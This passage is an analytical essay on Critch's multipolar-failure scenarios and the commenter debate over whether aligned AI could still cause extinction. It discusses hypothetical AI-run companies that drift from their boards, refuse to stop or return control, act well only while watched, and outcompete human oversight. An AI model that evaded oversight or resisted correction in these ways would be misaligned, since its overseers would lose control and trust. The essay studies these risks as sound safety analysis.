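In Critch's example of the walk, if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade her to go off alone. Similarly, he suspects that for some routes to extinction, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the arrangement they all work under.

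Critch argues that a robust process probably has some control loop that keeps it going. On the walk, the loop is each friend's wish to eat with the others. In the Production Web, it is competition, which removes slow producers and rewards fast ones. An observer who understands the loop can predict the general outcome without knowing the details. For example, if companies need faster payments, either the old banks will automate or automated rivals will replace them, so the observer can expect automated banking without knowing which will happen. Critch wondered whether "resilient" would be a better term than "robust".

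Feedback can also push a process further in one direction. Critch and Russell tell a story in which employers use a public algorithm to predict whether applicants are likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and more of them steal to meet their needs. The police use the same algorithm and arrest more of the unemployed, and news of the arrests raises the predicted risk further. A fair-minded employer can help the few people she hires, but the cycle continues. Critch sees a similar tendency in tightly coupled systems, whose parts depend on each other so closely that a fault in one spreads quickly to the rest. Engineers often fix the resulting problems by adding more couplings, so the system becomes more tightly coupled regardless of who the engineers are.

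### How a RAAP differs from an agent, an accident and a structural risk

Critch advises against treating a RAAP as an agent in its own right for the purposes of his essay, because doing so would add confusion. People can't bargain with competition or persuade it, and anyone who wants to alter it has to alter the conditions that produce it. For readers who still want to treat a RAAP as an agent, he sketches an informal test. The process must cut across the boundaries of its members, including some of what each one does and leaving out the rest. It must also tend to keep working when someone interferes with one member. A market would pass, since it includes a company's prices and contracts but not its staff events.

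An accident and a RAAP can be part of the same event. The malfunction in Flash War is an accident, and better detectors would make it rarer. Suppose each country's system has a 1 per cent chance each year of a false alarm that starts the war. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Halving the yearly chance lowers this to about 39 per cent. That is a large gain, but each side still threatens to annihilate the other, and any remaining error can start the war. The two countries could also make an error less deadly, for example by agreeing to wait an hour and talk before either retaliates.

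Not every structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense is a RAAP, because something must also bring a RAAP back to its course when it is disturbed. In their submarine-tracking example, if a crisis passes peacefully, nothing in the tracking draws the states back towards war. A RAAP also doesn't have to be a risk, as the walk to the restaurant shows.

### Two explanations of one outcome

Critch gives two explanations of the extinction in the Production Web. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part, although none was mainly responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce led to processes that removed people from control and eventually drove them extinct. He regards the two as compatible, in the way that chemistry and biology both describe the human body.

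The explanations lead to different remedies. The agent-focused remedy is to give every agent strong enough preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of people. The agent-agnostic remedy is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for the agents to deal with each other. Critch considers both valuable and probably necessary. The second is still a direction for research because, as he concedes, nobody has worked out what a tolerable level would be in any given industry, or what the people involved would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative.

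Critch describes preventing harmful RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own aims produce the result the designer wants. The fine that would make Alder and Birch keep human review is a small example. It does not require either firm to become more public-spirited, and it would work as well if both firms changed owners. He also borrows the sociologists' idea of a *field*, a social setting whose structure explains how the people in it behave, and his summary is that mechanisms create fields, which create RAAPs.

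Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the RAAP idea, explained in a comment posted as tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" means that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents who fill them. An analyst should therefore ask whether the market has monopolies and unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, before asking what any one firm will do. Gilbert thought that multipolar failure would most likely come through particular market failures, and that these might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

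That is hard to reconcile with the Production Web, where competition causes the trouble, because antitrust law is supposed to protect competition. Breaking up a dominant AI company could create more rivals racing to automate. But antitrust action would help if it stopped a few companies from controlling their regulators or shutting out more careful competitors.

The difference between the two remedies also matters to people who deploy AI systems now. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across several organisations, separates the controls that one organisation can apply from those that need coordinated action. A bank can limit what its own agents spend, but it needs other banks to join in a shared rule on how agents identify themselves to each other. If a failure is a RAAP, the bank's own controls will protect it for a time without stopping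 the process. Critch and Russell want public regulation for this reason. They point out that consumers cannot taste small amounts of lead in food, which can damage mental health over years, and that the US Food and Drug Administration tests food so that consumers do not have to. They want a body with comparable influence over algorithms.

### A bank run, an arms race and competing regulators

A hypothetical bank has 100 depositors with 1,000 dollars each. It keeps 40,000 dollars in cash and has lent out 60,000, and if it has to sell the loans quickly it gets half their value. If 40 people or fewer withdraw, the bank pays them from its cash and the others lose nothing. If everyone withdraws, the bank can raise only 70,000 dollars, and the last 30 people in the queue get nothing. A depositor who expects more than 40 others to withdraw is therefore better off joining them.

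Once that expectation takes hold, the run looks like a RAAP. It does not matter who stands at the front of the queue, and if the bank's manager talks one customer into leaving the queue, its growing length will probably bring him back. The run is robust only beyond this tipping point, since ten nervous withdrawals have no effect before it. It is also agnostic about depositors but not about every agent, because a central bank can end the run alone by lending the bank enough cash. Deposit insurance can prevent a run from starting without changing any depositor's character. The definition therefore gives a clear answer only if we specify which agents can be swapped and which disturbances the process must withstand.

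Suppose two governments in an arms race each spend 100 billion dollars on weapons. Every year, each spends 5 billion more than the other spent the year before, so after two years both spend 110 billion. If the first government freezes its budget in the third year, the second still spends 115 billion. In the fourth year the first spends 120 billion, exactly what it would have spent without the freeze. The second stays at 115 billion that year because of the freeze, but then the race continues. Replacing a president would not stop it either, if the new one followed the same rule.

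But suppose that the new president spends 5 billion plus only half of what the rival spent. If the rival keeps to its old rule, both budgets will gradually fall, towards 15 billion for the first country and 20 billion for the second. One of two participants can thus reverse the process by responding differently, while one company in a market of thousands could not, because others would take its customers. States may face some similar pressure if a rival attacks or threatens a country that has disarmed. Whether an arms race is agent-agnostic therefore depends partly on how many parties there are and on what happens to the one that stops. Frontier AI development involves few companies and fewer governments, and may resemble the arms race more than the market.

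Critch stresses that some RAAPs are good. His example is a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for regulatory markets, in which competition among regulators would help regulation keep pace with technology that many parties develop at once. A government might, for instance, require every AI company to hire one of several licensed private regulators. If a regulator went bankrupt, its clients would move to another. If one invented a cheaper safety test, the others would have to copy it or lose business, so oversight would improve regardless of which regulators were in the market.

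The same competition could ruin the scheme. Companies would like to hire the most lenient regulator, just as the companies in the banking version of the Production Web moved to the most lenient countries. The government would have to check results and withdraw the licences of regulators whose clients caused harm. This control loop makes the process a good one, but it depends on a single agent, the government. If the government were captured or inattentive, the process would still be robust but would tend towards lax oversight.

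Critch's other example is high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Social scientists including Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd LaPorte have studied them, and the AI researcher Tom Dietterich proposed that AI developers learn from these organisations. Critch agrees, and credits their safety to beneficial processes that people carry out but that do not depend on particular individuals. A rule that anyone on a shift may halt an operation would be one such process, since it still works when the most careful engineer is absent. Critch also describes Russell's view that a technological society as a whole will have to learn what people value to keep benefiting them. On that view, a good RAAP would have to do some of the learning that researchers usually assign to individual machines.

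### Whether companies always choose the efficient option

LessWrong's users later reviewed the forum's posts from 2021, and Critch's essay finished twentieth in the *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. In a review included in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi called it one of the most important posts on AI catastrophe because it showed that no agent had to take over the world for a catastrophe to happen. He said he had made everyone he mentored study it. Another reader replied that the biggest problems did involve agents and that the essay distracted from them.

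Shimi also found some of the assumptions unconvincing. When someone asked which, he said that nearly all the stories assume a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big, and customers may turn against companies that automate. He expected that further work on the stories could deal with most of these factors.

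The objection affects some steps much more than others. It applies strongly to the spread of management software, which requires companies that refuse the software to lose enough business that they give in or close. It also applies strongly to the step at which strict countries relax their rules, because a rich country can accept slower growth for decades as long as its voters prefer that.

To form a closed loop, the web needs only one automated supplier of each thing it uses, in any country. A hundred slow steelmakers do not matter if one fast one joins. The loop would stay open only if every supplier of some essential input held back, which could happen in an industry such as electricity, where governments license the producers.

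The step at which people can no longer do without the web also depends on market efficiency, this time across the whole economy. If human-run farms and power stations survive, even if they are expensive to run, people can shut down the automated companies and still eat. Critch's story requires these farms and power stations to disappear, or to shrink until they cannot feed everyone. Flash War does not depend on market efficiency. The fast version of the Production Web depends on it less than the slow versions do, because its new organisations grow by making deals with existing companies, which do not need to automate first.

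Inefficiency may also merely delay the outcome. Suppose human-run and automated companies begin with equal sales, and the ratio of automated to human-run sales grows by 10 per cent a year. The human-run share falls from a half to about 28 per cent after ten years, 13 per cent after twenty and 5 per cent after thirty. If the ratio doubles every year, the share is 3 per cent after five years. Inefficient companies therefore do not refute the story, but the strength of competition decides whether governments have five years to respond or thirty. Critch's essay does not estimate that strength, but it mentions historical research which found that industries have also raced to the top or the middle on safety, and that competition probably works differently in different industries.

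### What would show that a process is a RAAP

The stories are not evidence that such a process exists, because an author can always vary who automates first and keep the ending the same, as Critch did. He suggests that readers who find the versions easy to imagine probably do so because they find the underlying market forces realistic. Their reaction shows what they believe about markets. Those beliefs may be right, but the essay does not measure the forces.

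Two tests follow from the definition. To test robustness, one would disturb the process and see whether it returns to its course. For example, if a company suspends automation for a year, do its customers leave, and does it then resume? To test agent-agnosticism, one would put a different agent in the same role and see whether the outcome changes. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a chain of AI agents that answers questions about public data, and tests it by removing one agent at a time. Without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, the chain failed completely in 243 to 280 cases. Without the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report, the answers only got worse. This shows that the roles matter, but leaves open whether a different agent in each role would have done as well.

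An experiment in *LCO* (2026) comes closer. Language-model agents competed for attention in a setting like Twitter, each revising its output in light of the most engaging posts from all of them. The measure of harmful side effects reached 68.88 per cent with ordinary agents and 26.08 per cent with agents that used the paper's method for keeping to constraints. Competition made the harm worse, but how much worse depended heavily on the choice of agent, so this process was not fully agent-agnostic. The result does not settle whether cautious agents would last in a real market, where less engaging agents might lose their users and disappear. To detect that control loop, an experiment would have to let agents enter and leave, and run for long enough.

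Real events are harder to interpret. Critch and Russell describe the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes before people reversed the damage. The crash supports the claim that harm can come from interaction between agents. But a single crash cannot show that other algorithms would have produced the same result, and the recovery suggests that nothing kept the market down.

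Agents may also reach similar outcomes because they are copies of one another, which is a simpler explanation than competition. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that AI agents built alike can fail together on the same unusual input, and that an observer may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. This matters for the Production Web because all the companies in the slow versions use variants of one published algorithm. If they ended up with the same dangerous objectives, the shared software might be the cause, and the remedy would be to vary or correct it. Telling these explanations apart would require studying companies that face the same competition but use unrelated systems, and companies that use the same system but face little competition.

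Researchers could also test institutions directly. *system level safety evaluations* (2025) proposes setting groups of cooperating AI agents against simulated institutions and checking whether societies still end up with accurate beliefs and whether the institutions still reward the search for truth. If an institution failed in the same way against many different groups of agents, and stopped failing when its rules changed, that would be good evidence of an agent-agnostic process. Such tests would cover only the institutions that researchers can simulate well.

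Anyone who makes the claim also has to specify the outcome and the period in advance. "Companies will eventually automate more" is consistent with almost any observation, including a century in which people kept control of every company. A testable version would be "Within ten years of the first fully automated steelmaker, human-run steelmakers will sell less than a tenth of the world's steel, whichever countries try to protect them."

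## Whether this could happen if every AI system were aligned

In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, readers argued about whether the AI systems in Critch's stories were aligned. If they were, humanity could die out even if every company and government had an AI system that tried to do what its user wanted. Otherwise, the stories describe the familiar danger of AI systems with the wrong goals, with those systems spread across many companies. Critch argued mainly with Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment.

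### Why an aligned company would stop serving its owners

Kosoy thought the automated companies were an ordinary alignment failure, because their management programs and DAOs did not pursue the goals of their users and owners. She thought having several systems might cause two problems that a single system would not. Systems loyal to different users might reach a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached, as Alder and Birch do. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, and would be at a disadvantage if they gave up performance for safety. She suspected that nobody could remove this disadvantage entirely, in which case aligned systems would need a significant head start. But she did not think Critch's stories illustrated either problem.

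Christiano questioned the plot step by step, asking why a company aligned with its shareholders would aim to maximise production. He accepted that competition makes companies produce and reinvest a great deal. An aligned company would also automate, trade with the other automated companies and run its factories about as efficiently as possible. But competition rewards production whatever the producer's purpose. Two steelmakers could run identical mills, although one will eventually spend its profits on its shareholders' health and the other on more mills. He asked how the owners lose their claim on the profits.

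He could think of two answers. One was that aligned chief executives might eventually hand over to unaligned ones, in which case he agreed with Kosoy. The other was that they might want to benefit people but would fall behind their rivals if they spent money on that now. He asked why, in that case, they could not accumulate resources much as their rivals do and still let the shareholders decide how to use them.

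The ending also puzzled him. When food and oxygen run short, the companies still manage to supply one another with electricity and new factories. A company that served its owners would put the same effort into securing their air and water. It would also have told its board much earlier where things were heading, because it would consider a disaster for its owners a disaster by its own standards.

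Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even today. A company tries to raise its share price, and it can do so in ways that hurt its shareholders. It might poison the town they live in, exploit them as locked-in customers, or ruin a competitor they have also invested in. An AI system that faithfully maximised the share price could do all of this more efficiently. Whether we call it aligned depends on whom we count as its principal, since it would serve the company as a legal body and harm its owners. But shareholders who were running out of air would presumably vote to change its instructions, and the story still needs an explanation of why that would not work.

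Christiano also pointed out that Critch's argument seemed to apply equally to trade between people. People who produce more gain influence, yet most production still goes toward things people want. Critch replied that humanity was on a slippery slope in this respect, and that many people feel used by employers and institutions in ways that have little to do with their values. Christiano took this as a sign that the economy serves investors and managers better than ordinary workers. This complaint is common and important, but it does not show that companies fail their shareholders.

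### The automated chief executive

Critch asked his critics to name a single decision in the stories that showed serious misalignment. Christiano conceded that the stories contained too few concrete decisions to tell. Critch said he should have written "bargaining failure" in more places. A bargaining failure is an outcome that all the parties consider worse than an agreement they could have made.

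He then described how one company might reach that point. At first its automated chief executive meets the board regularly, in what Critch called alignment check-ins, and the directors' comments keep its decisions close to what they want. The board comes to find these meetings slow and bureaucratic, and tells the system to act more and more without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop, and Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle. By the end, each board has approved every step of its own company's drift away from human interests.

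Critch also objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no property rather than a quantity, because research can raise it but will probably never make it perfect. He considered it unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1. For example, 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, whereas 1 to the power of a million is still 1.

How much this matters depends on whether errors build on each other. If a bank's system decides a million separate loans and gets 0.01 per cent of them wrong, the bank has 100 bad decisions and little to worry about. Critch's multiplication applies when each decision affects the aims behind the next one, for example when a system repeatedly redesigns itself or appoints its successor. After 1,000 such decisions, about 90 per cent of the original quality remains, so a board that checked in regularly and restored it could prevent the collapse. Critch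 doubted that a nearly aligned system would correct itself without such help.

Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, but he said the systems in Critch's story were very poorly aligned because they knew they could do much better for their principals and did not care. He argued that alignment research tries to prevent exactly the kind of behavior in which a system keeps a board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants, takes someone's property and refuses to return it, or behaves well only while someone can check. He wrote that these "aren't complicated or borderline cases."

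Part of this disagreement arises because Critch's automated chief executive could behave in two different ways. It might warn the board of the consequences of acting quickly, do so on the board's orders, and still stop and pay out the company's money when the board asks. That system would be intent-aligned, and the mistake would be the board's. If it refused to stop, it would be misaligned, whatever the board had approved earlier. The original story supports Kosoy and Christiano, because people in it cannot stop the companies, whose real objectives are unreadable networks of numbers. When Christiano said that these objectives sounded misaligned, Critch answered that he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was willing to use Christiano's word.

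Even when every AI system obeys its company's board, the outcome can still be bad if no company can save its owners by stopping alone. Suppose 1,000 companies of equal size are using up the air and it will last 20 years. If one board orders its company to stop, the air lasts about a week longer, and that company loses its business. Each system could then do exactly what its board wants, given what the others are doing, and everyone would suffocate. This is the game between Alder and Birch with more players and a worse outcome. The disaster requires only that the boards, and the governments above them, fail for 20 years to agree on a limit they would all prefer.

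One commenter gave an example in which two powerful AI systems are slightly misaligned, each giving a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. Both have been trained to play Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless contest for resources, the systems may make the Earth uninhabitable.

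As an invented example, suppose each system gives a weight of 0.9 to humanity's losses and 0.1 to gaining resources. Suppose also that humanity loses 100 if all the systems grab resources, and that each system causes an equal part of the loss. With two systems, each causes a loss of 50, which it weights as 45, so it grabs resources only if they are worth more than 450 to it. With 1,000 systems, each causes a loss of 0.1, and resources worth just over 0.9 are enough. A small flaw in alignment therefore matters more as the number of systems grows. The weight on resources need not be a flaw, however. A system that serves one company may pursue resources because its owners want them, and better intent alignment would not change that.

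The commenter doubted the example, arguing that an AI system that chose its plans by predicting what people would approve of would avoid such a contest. The commenter also argued that systems that were bad at bargaining would probably be bad at acquiring resources too. They might cripple each other or leave one of them in charge rather than ruin the Earth together, and having one in charge would be acceptable if it were mostly aligned.

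Another reader suggested that the dispute depended on how hard check-ins are. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, a system that skips it starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch thought. If a check-in takes a large fraction as much effort as training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The reader guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as systems became more capable, and that Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for companies that wanted to compete.

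### How fast competition removes human values

Critch's underlying worry was that organisations with no plan except to acquire more tend to beat organisations that want something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that they would win, but only very slowly. He imagined an economy in which people save 99 per cent of their income on average, while one person saves 95 per cent. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

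How much of her share the person keeps depends on how saving turns into growth. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, her wealth multiplies by 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, while the economy multiplies by 10,000, so her share falls to about 0.69 of what it was. If instead she keeps 95 per cent of her wealth each time the economy doubles, while others keep 99 per cent, her share falls to about 0.58 of what it was, since a 10,000-fold expansion contains about 13.3 doublings and (95/99)^13.3 is about 0.58.

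Christiano's "about half" therefore slightly overstates the loss, and the smaller loss strengthens his argument. On the first method, her share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. On either method, she ends up thousands of times richer, and the 5 per cent she sets aside for spending is worth roughly 300 times her entire starting income.

But people do not save 95 per cent today. Christiano put the global savings rate at 25 per cent and expected power-seeking organisations to save nearly everything. If people kept saving 25 per cent against an average of 99, the same growth would, by the first method, make them ten times richer but leave them with about a thousandth of their original share and almost no influence.

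This would happen only if people's spending rose with their income. Suppose instead that they live off their investments and keep spending what they spend now. That is like putting three quarters of their wealth into a fund that pays their living costs and reinvesting everything the other quarter earns. That quarter would grow as fast as the wealth of a rival that spends nothing, so people's wealth relative to the rival's would fall to a quarter of what it was and no further. If AI raised the return on investment tenfold, a fund of 7.5 per cent of their wealth would cover the same costs. This supports Christiano's claim that people could live well on a small part of what they own at the start. But the calculation treats humanity as a single owner, and people who lost their wages and owned nothing would need others to share.

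Christiano noted that taxes normally move far more money from high savers to low savers than his example requires. Critch could answer that low-tax countries would outgrow the rest, but Christiano thought this would be even slower, and trivial compared with what countries seize from each other in wars. He thought competition would do more obvious harm if countries raced to claim space without secure property rights, or if blocs that saved more attacked those that saved less. In those cases, he argued, people should be discussing treaties, and it hardly matters whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

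Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but disputed that this would hold early in a multipolar takeoff, when organisations that ignored human values might quickly overtake the rest. Christiano asked what advantage those organisations would have. He considered whether misaligned systems might be easier to build, whether their owners might save more and pay less tax, or whether keeping the planet habitable might take vast resources. He found the last idea implausible, and if misaligned systems were easier to build, the problem would again be alignment. Critch answered that the main burden would be coordinating to protect human values while any party could gain by giving them up.

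Human oversight would slow a company's growth, which the savings example leaves out because everyone in it earns the same return. Suppose oversight reduces a company's growth rate by a tenth. By the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, it has grown about 4,000-fold and has about 40% of its original share. If oversight halves the growth rate, the company has grown only 100-fold and has 1% of its original share. Christiano's conclusion holds in the first case but not the second. The exchange contains no estimate of how much oversight would slow growth, and neither man could have measured it in 2021.

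### The subculture argument

Critch then tried to show how human values could lose even with aligned technology. Two cultures, A and B, both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A′, whose technology is aligned with its members, comes to value efficient business above everything else. The shift is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. A′ gradually dominates public discussion in A and makes A more productive, for instance by building fully automated companies. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders can no longer suppress A′, so B lets a similar subculture grow. People who do not care whether humanity survives gain power in both cultures, until they too lose control, perhaps through carelessness or perhaps willingly.

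This story comes closest to a catastrophe in which every AI system does what its user wants. It still has a gap near the end, because people whose machines obey them keep control unless they choose to give it up or make a serious mistake. Critch's essay mentions a related case by the researcher Katja Grace, in which an AI system gives a businessman called Bob a thriving business and takes control of the distant future in return. Bob gets what he wants at everyone else's expense, but the example requires misalignment as well as a selfish user, since the system has its own aims for the future.

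Christiano asked why A′ would outcompete B. People who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain future influence, and can look after everyone with a small part of their resources. He suggested that Critch might have in mind Wei Dai's argument that groups with uniform values might beat groups with mixed values because their members coordinate better. For example, researchers who share their users' values can give away their results, while researchers with different values may withhold them to get a better price. AI might increase this advantage.

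Critch said this was an important part of what he meant. The easiest way for people in B to gain influence may be to invest in A′ or copy it. Organisations like A′ then multiply, and because they share the simple aim of gaining power, they have many chances to work together. They also have a reason to hide their intentions from everyone else. The human cultures, meanwhile, cannot agree on which of them should win. In Critch's summary, competitors can easily cooperate by accident on building production-maximising systems that destroy them all.

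Christiano replied that the companies in the Production Web do not share an aim in this way. Each pursues its own profit and influence, and a company that gave up profit to help another would lose ground. In his example, if American widget companies shared their discoveries freely with Chinese ones, both industries might make more widgets, but the American companies would do worse than those that charged for their discoveries. Competition would therefore favour charging, which would also benefit the United States. He saw no reason for widget makers to cooperate across borders more readily than the two countries could, and asked Critch for a concrete example.

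Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Economists recognise that such a deal can raise both companies' profits. If a steel monopoly and a machinery monopoly each add a large margin to what they sell the other, both can end up selling too little. But a company whose owners care about humanity could sign the same deal, so it gives A′ no advantage unless companies without human oversight can negotiate such deals much faster. That is again a claim about how much oversight disadvantages a company.

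Critch also thought that companies and countries would find it easier to strike bargains over simple objectives, such as more production, than over complex ones, such as safeguarding human values. Two companies can count the tonnes of steel they have promised each other, while two governments may argue for years about whether a factory has made life worse. Christiano's own 2019 essay made a similar distinction between goals people can measure quickly and goals they cannot. If Critch is right, aligned machines could make good deals for their owners on everything measurable and still leave what is hard to measure unprotected. This does not require producers to be generous to one another, so the widget objection does not apply. It does require owners to accept these deals because they don't notice what they are losing or can't protect it in a contract.

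The exchange stopped there without agreement. Critch said he planned to turn the main confusions into one or more new concepts for another post.

### Whether aligned systems would make the bargain themselves

Kosoy restated Critch's argument in a form she found more persuasive. In her version, aligning a system makes it somewhat less capable. In a competitive market, systems must therefore gradually give up alignment for capability or go out of business, unless they can cooperate by making deals to remain aligned. Because these deals benefit everyone who joins, commercial incentives favour cooperative systems once people know how to build them, and regulators need only deal with the few who irrationally refuse.

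She then identified a weakness. Once each system serves its own user, users could have their systems design cooperative successors. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to modify itself to cooperate if it thought there was a small chance that others would do the same. For example, suppose Alder's system commits to keeping human review if it can verify that Birch's system has made the same commitment, and to dropping review otherwise. If Birch refuses, Alder earns 4 million a year, as it would have anyway. If Birch makes the same commitment, both earn 8 million. Another commenter wondered why several automated chief executives would not go to their boards, describe the danger and propose a joint scheme.

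Critch agreed that such a bargain would be a success, but he expected it to fail without new research on how to reach one. In his scenario, company boards have stopped meeting with their AI systems, and the law may forbid the deal. The bargain also works only if each party can verify the other's commitment, which becomes harder with thousands of companies in many countries.

Shulman answered that companies don't have to manage this alone, since a few governments could do it for them. In 2021 he put the yearly output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over 40 trillion dollars and China's at over 14 trillion, in a world economy of over 130 trillion. Only the world figure appears to be adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, so the comparison understates how concentrated economic power was. He thought AI and computing were even more concentrated.

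Shulman pointed out that the major powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He argued that if alignment works well enough to keep a government's own AI system from blatantly lying to it about a coming extermination, very capable AI advisers would tell each power's leaders that unregulated AI, or a conflict over it, would kill them along with everyone else. At home, the advisers would help officials identify and stop any company or AI system that tried to overthrow the government. Internationally, the few powers that mattered could force a slowdown and bear the losses while staying ahead of everyone smaller. Shulman concluded that good one-to-one alignment basically blocks Critch's scenarios, except in a world where AI lets tiny companies or countries match the great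 powers in AI or weapons of mass destruction before those powers can prevent it.

Leaders would also have to act on the advice. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, a later comment on similar proposals, raises climate change as a counterexample. Despite a scientific consensus that the consequences will be dire, governments still don't coordinate enough action, because political systems are slow, serve short-term interests and avoid unpopular measures. Shulman had anticipated this comparison. He expected leaders facing imminent death to behave more as they have towards nuclear war, which threatens them personally, than as they have towards climate change, where they must make sacrifices now for benefits that others receive later. He has also suggested that ignoring AI advice with a good record would come to look more like falsifying accounts than like an honest mistake.

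The comparison with nuclear war fits a machine rebellion expected next year better than it fits the slow versions of Critch's Production Web story. In those, people enjoy cheap goods for years while gradually losing control, and a government that acted early would have to take those goods from its voters to avert a danger that only its advisers could see. A truthful forecast would still help, since leaders might believe an adviser that had been right about everything else. But the incentives at that stage resemble those of climate policy, and by the time they resemble those of nuclear deterrence, the companies may be too well defended to stop.

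Shulman's exception raises the question of whether the number of powers would stay small. A later post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes a world in which self-improving AI systems, each loyal to its own user, spread until there is a disaster. It suggests that humanity could survive for a time if a handful of governments controlled all such systems, but not indefinitely unless the systems found a way to coordinate that no human has thought of. The post assumes that advanced AI becomes easy to obtain, whereas Shulman assumed that great powers would prevent this.

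### Loyal but incompetent systems

One commenter offered Shulman a version of Flash War in which nobody is disloyal and nobody knowingly takes a huge risk. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely competent at making them. The systems make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, tell their leaders about them, and persuade the leaders in good faith that this is the best strategy and will not lead to catastrophe. Something then triggers the commitments. Either the war moves too fast for people to intervene, or the leaders decide their best chance is to let the systems continue. The systems bargain badly and cannot tell how determined the other side is, so they fight until humanity is extinct or cannot recover.

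This scenario satisfies the definition of intent alignment, since every system tries to do what its principal wants but fails. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over military decisions so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. Bargaining could still end in mutual destruction, but this should not be a surprise on average, because an aligned system would report the danger and its estimates would be about right.

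The commenter was less sure. Leaders might see their systems do well in many fields and wrongly assume they did equally well in this one, and competition might lead them to skip the tests that would show otherwise. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might fear that doing so during a war would put them at a decisive disadvantage. If they could judge their systems accurately, it might be because researchers had already built the simulations and inspection tools needed to test how AI systems behave in conflicts.

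Shulman's reply rules out only some versions of the story, because accurate forecasts would prevent wars that surprise everybody but not wars that leaders knowingly risk. In the earlier Flash War calculation, a yearly risk of 1 per cent on each side grew to about 63 per cent over fifty years. An honest adviser could report both numbers, and a president with a few years left in office might still look at the yearly figure, judge that backing down was more dangerous, and leave the threat in place. Shulman conceded that even with aligned advisers on both sides, the American and Chinese governments might knowingly accept enormous risks and ruin the world, although he considered this unlikely.

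### Critch's odds

Critch took Shulman to be claiming that American and Chinese culture would not race to the bottom in giving up human control of AI. He asked Shulman for a percentage and gave his own estimates. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control over their technology and the safety of what it does, until humanity unintentionally went extinct. He saw at most about a 3 per cent chance of one power taking over the world. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

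The first number is a minimum and the second a maximum, so Critch considered the race at least three times as likely as the takeover. He did not show how he arrived at either number, and the two outcomes differ in kind, because people could survive a takeover. Critch also allowed that the systems in his scenarios might be imperfectly aligned, so the 10 per cent is not the chance of extinction in a world of aligned systems.

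Shulman gave no number, but he pointed out the same ambiguity. If the scenario included rebellions by software from more than one company or country, he too thought it was a substantial possibility. One party might release rogue systems that outcompete others because they avoid the burden of alignment, or a fault in a leading company's software might spread to everyone who used it. He thought reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk in either case. He agreed that competition was dangerous, mainly because it would lead people to give poorly aligned systems too much freedom.

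### What each side needs to be true

Rohin Shah, summarising Critch's essay for a newsletter on AI alignment, judged that the story depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would stop being plausible if either became much less severe. Critch agreed. The Production Web as he first told it is therefore not an example of catastrophe among well-aligned systems, and his case that one could happen depends on his later additions.

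For Kosoy, Christiano and Shulman to be right, companies must deploy systems that hand back control when their owners ask, even after years of working unsupervised. Human oversight must also cost little enough that careful owners keep a useful share of the world's resources while the economy transforms. Few enough powers must control advanced AI for a deal to be possible, and their leaders must believe an unwelcome forecast while they can still act on it. Aligning every system would guarantee only that the systems hand back control and that the forecast is honest, and the other conditions depend on economics and politics.

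For Critch to be right, one of those conditions has to fail. Companies and countries that skip oversight might gain so much from the extra speed in the first few years that careful ones become irrelevant before anyone regulates the careless ones. Or production might be so much easier to bargain over than human welfare that loyal AI systems give up what their owners care about most. Or leaders might understand the danger and take the risk anyway. The evidence in the exchange does not show that any of these is likely, but none of them requires an AI system that disobeys its user.

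Their most practical disagreement was about when companies would consider a system good enough to use. Critch expected them to wait only until it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage over competitors, a lower standard than being safe for a world full of such systems. Christiano thought this fit poorly with Critch's earlier view that reliability largely decides when companies deploy a technology. In the Production Web, companies choose less reliable systems because they are more capable, and even their owners end up with nothing.

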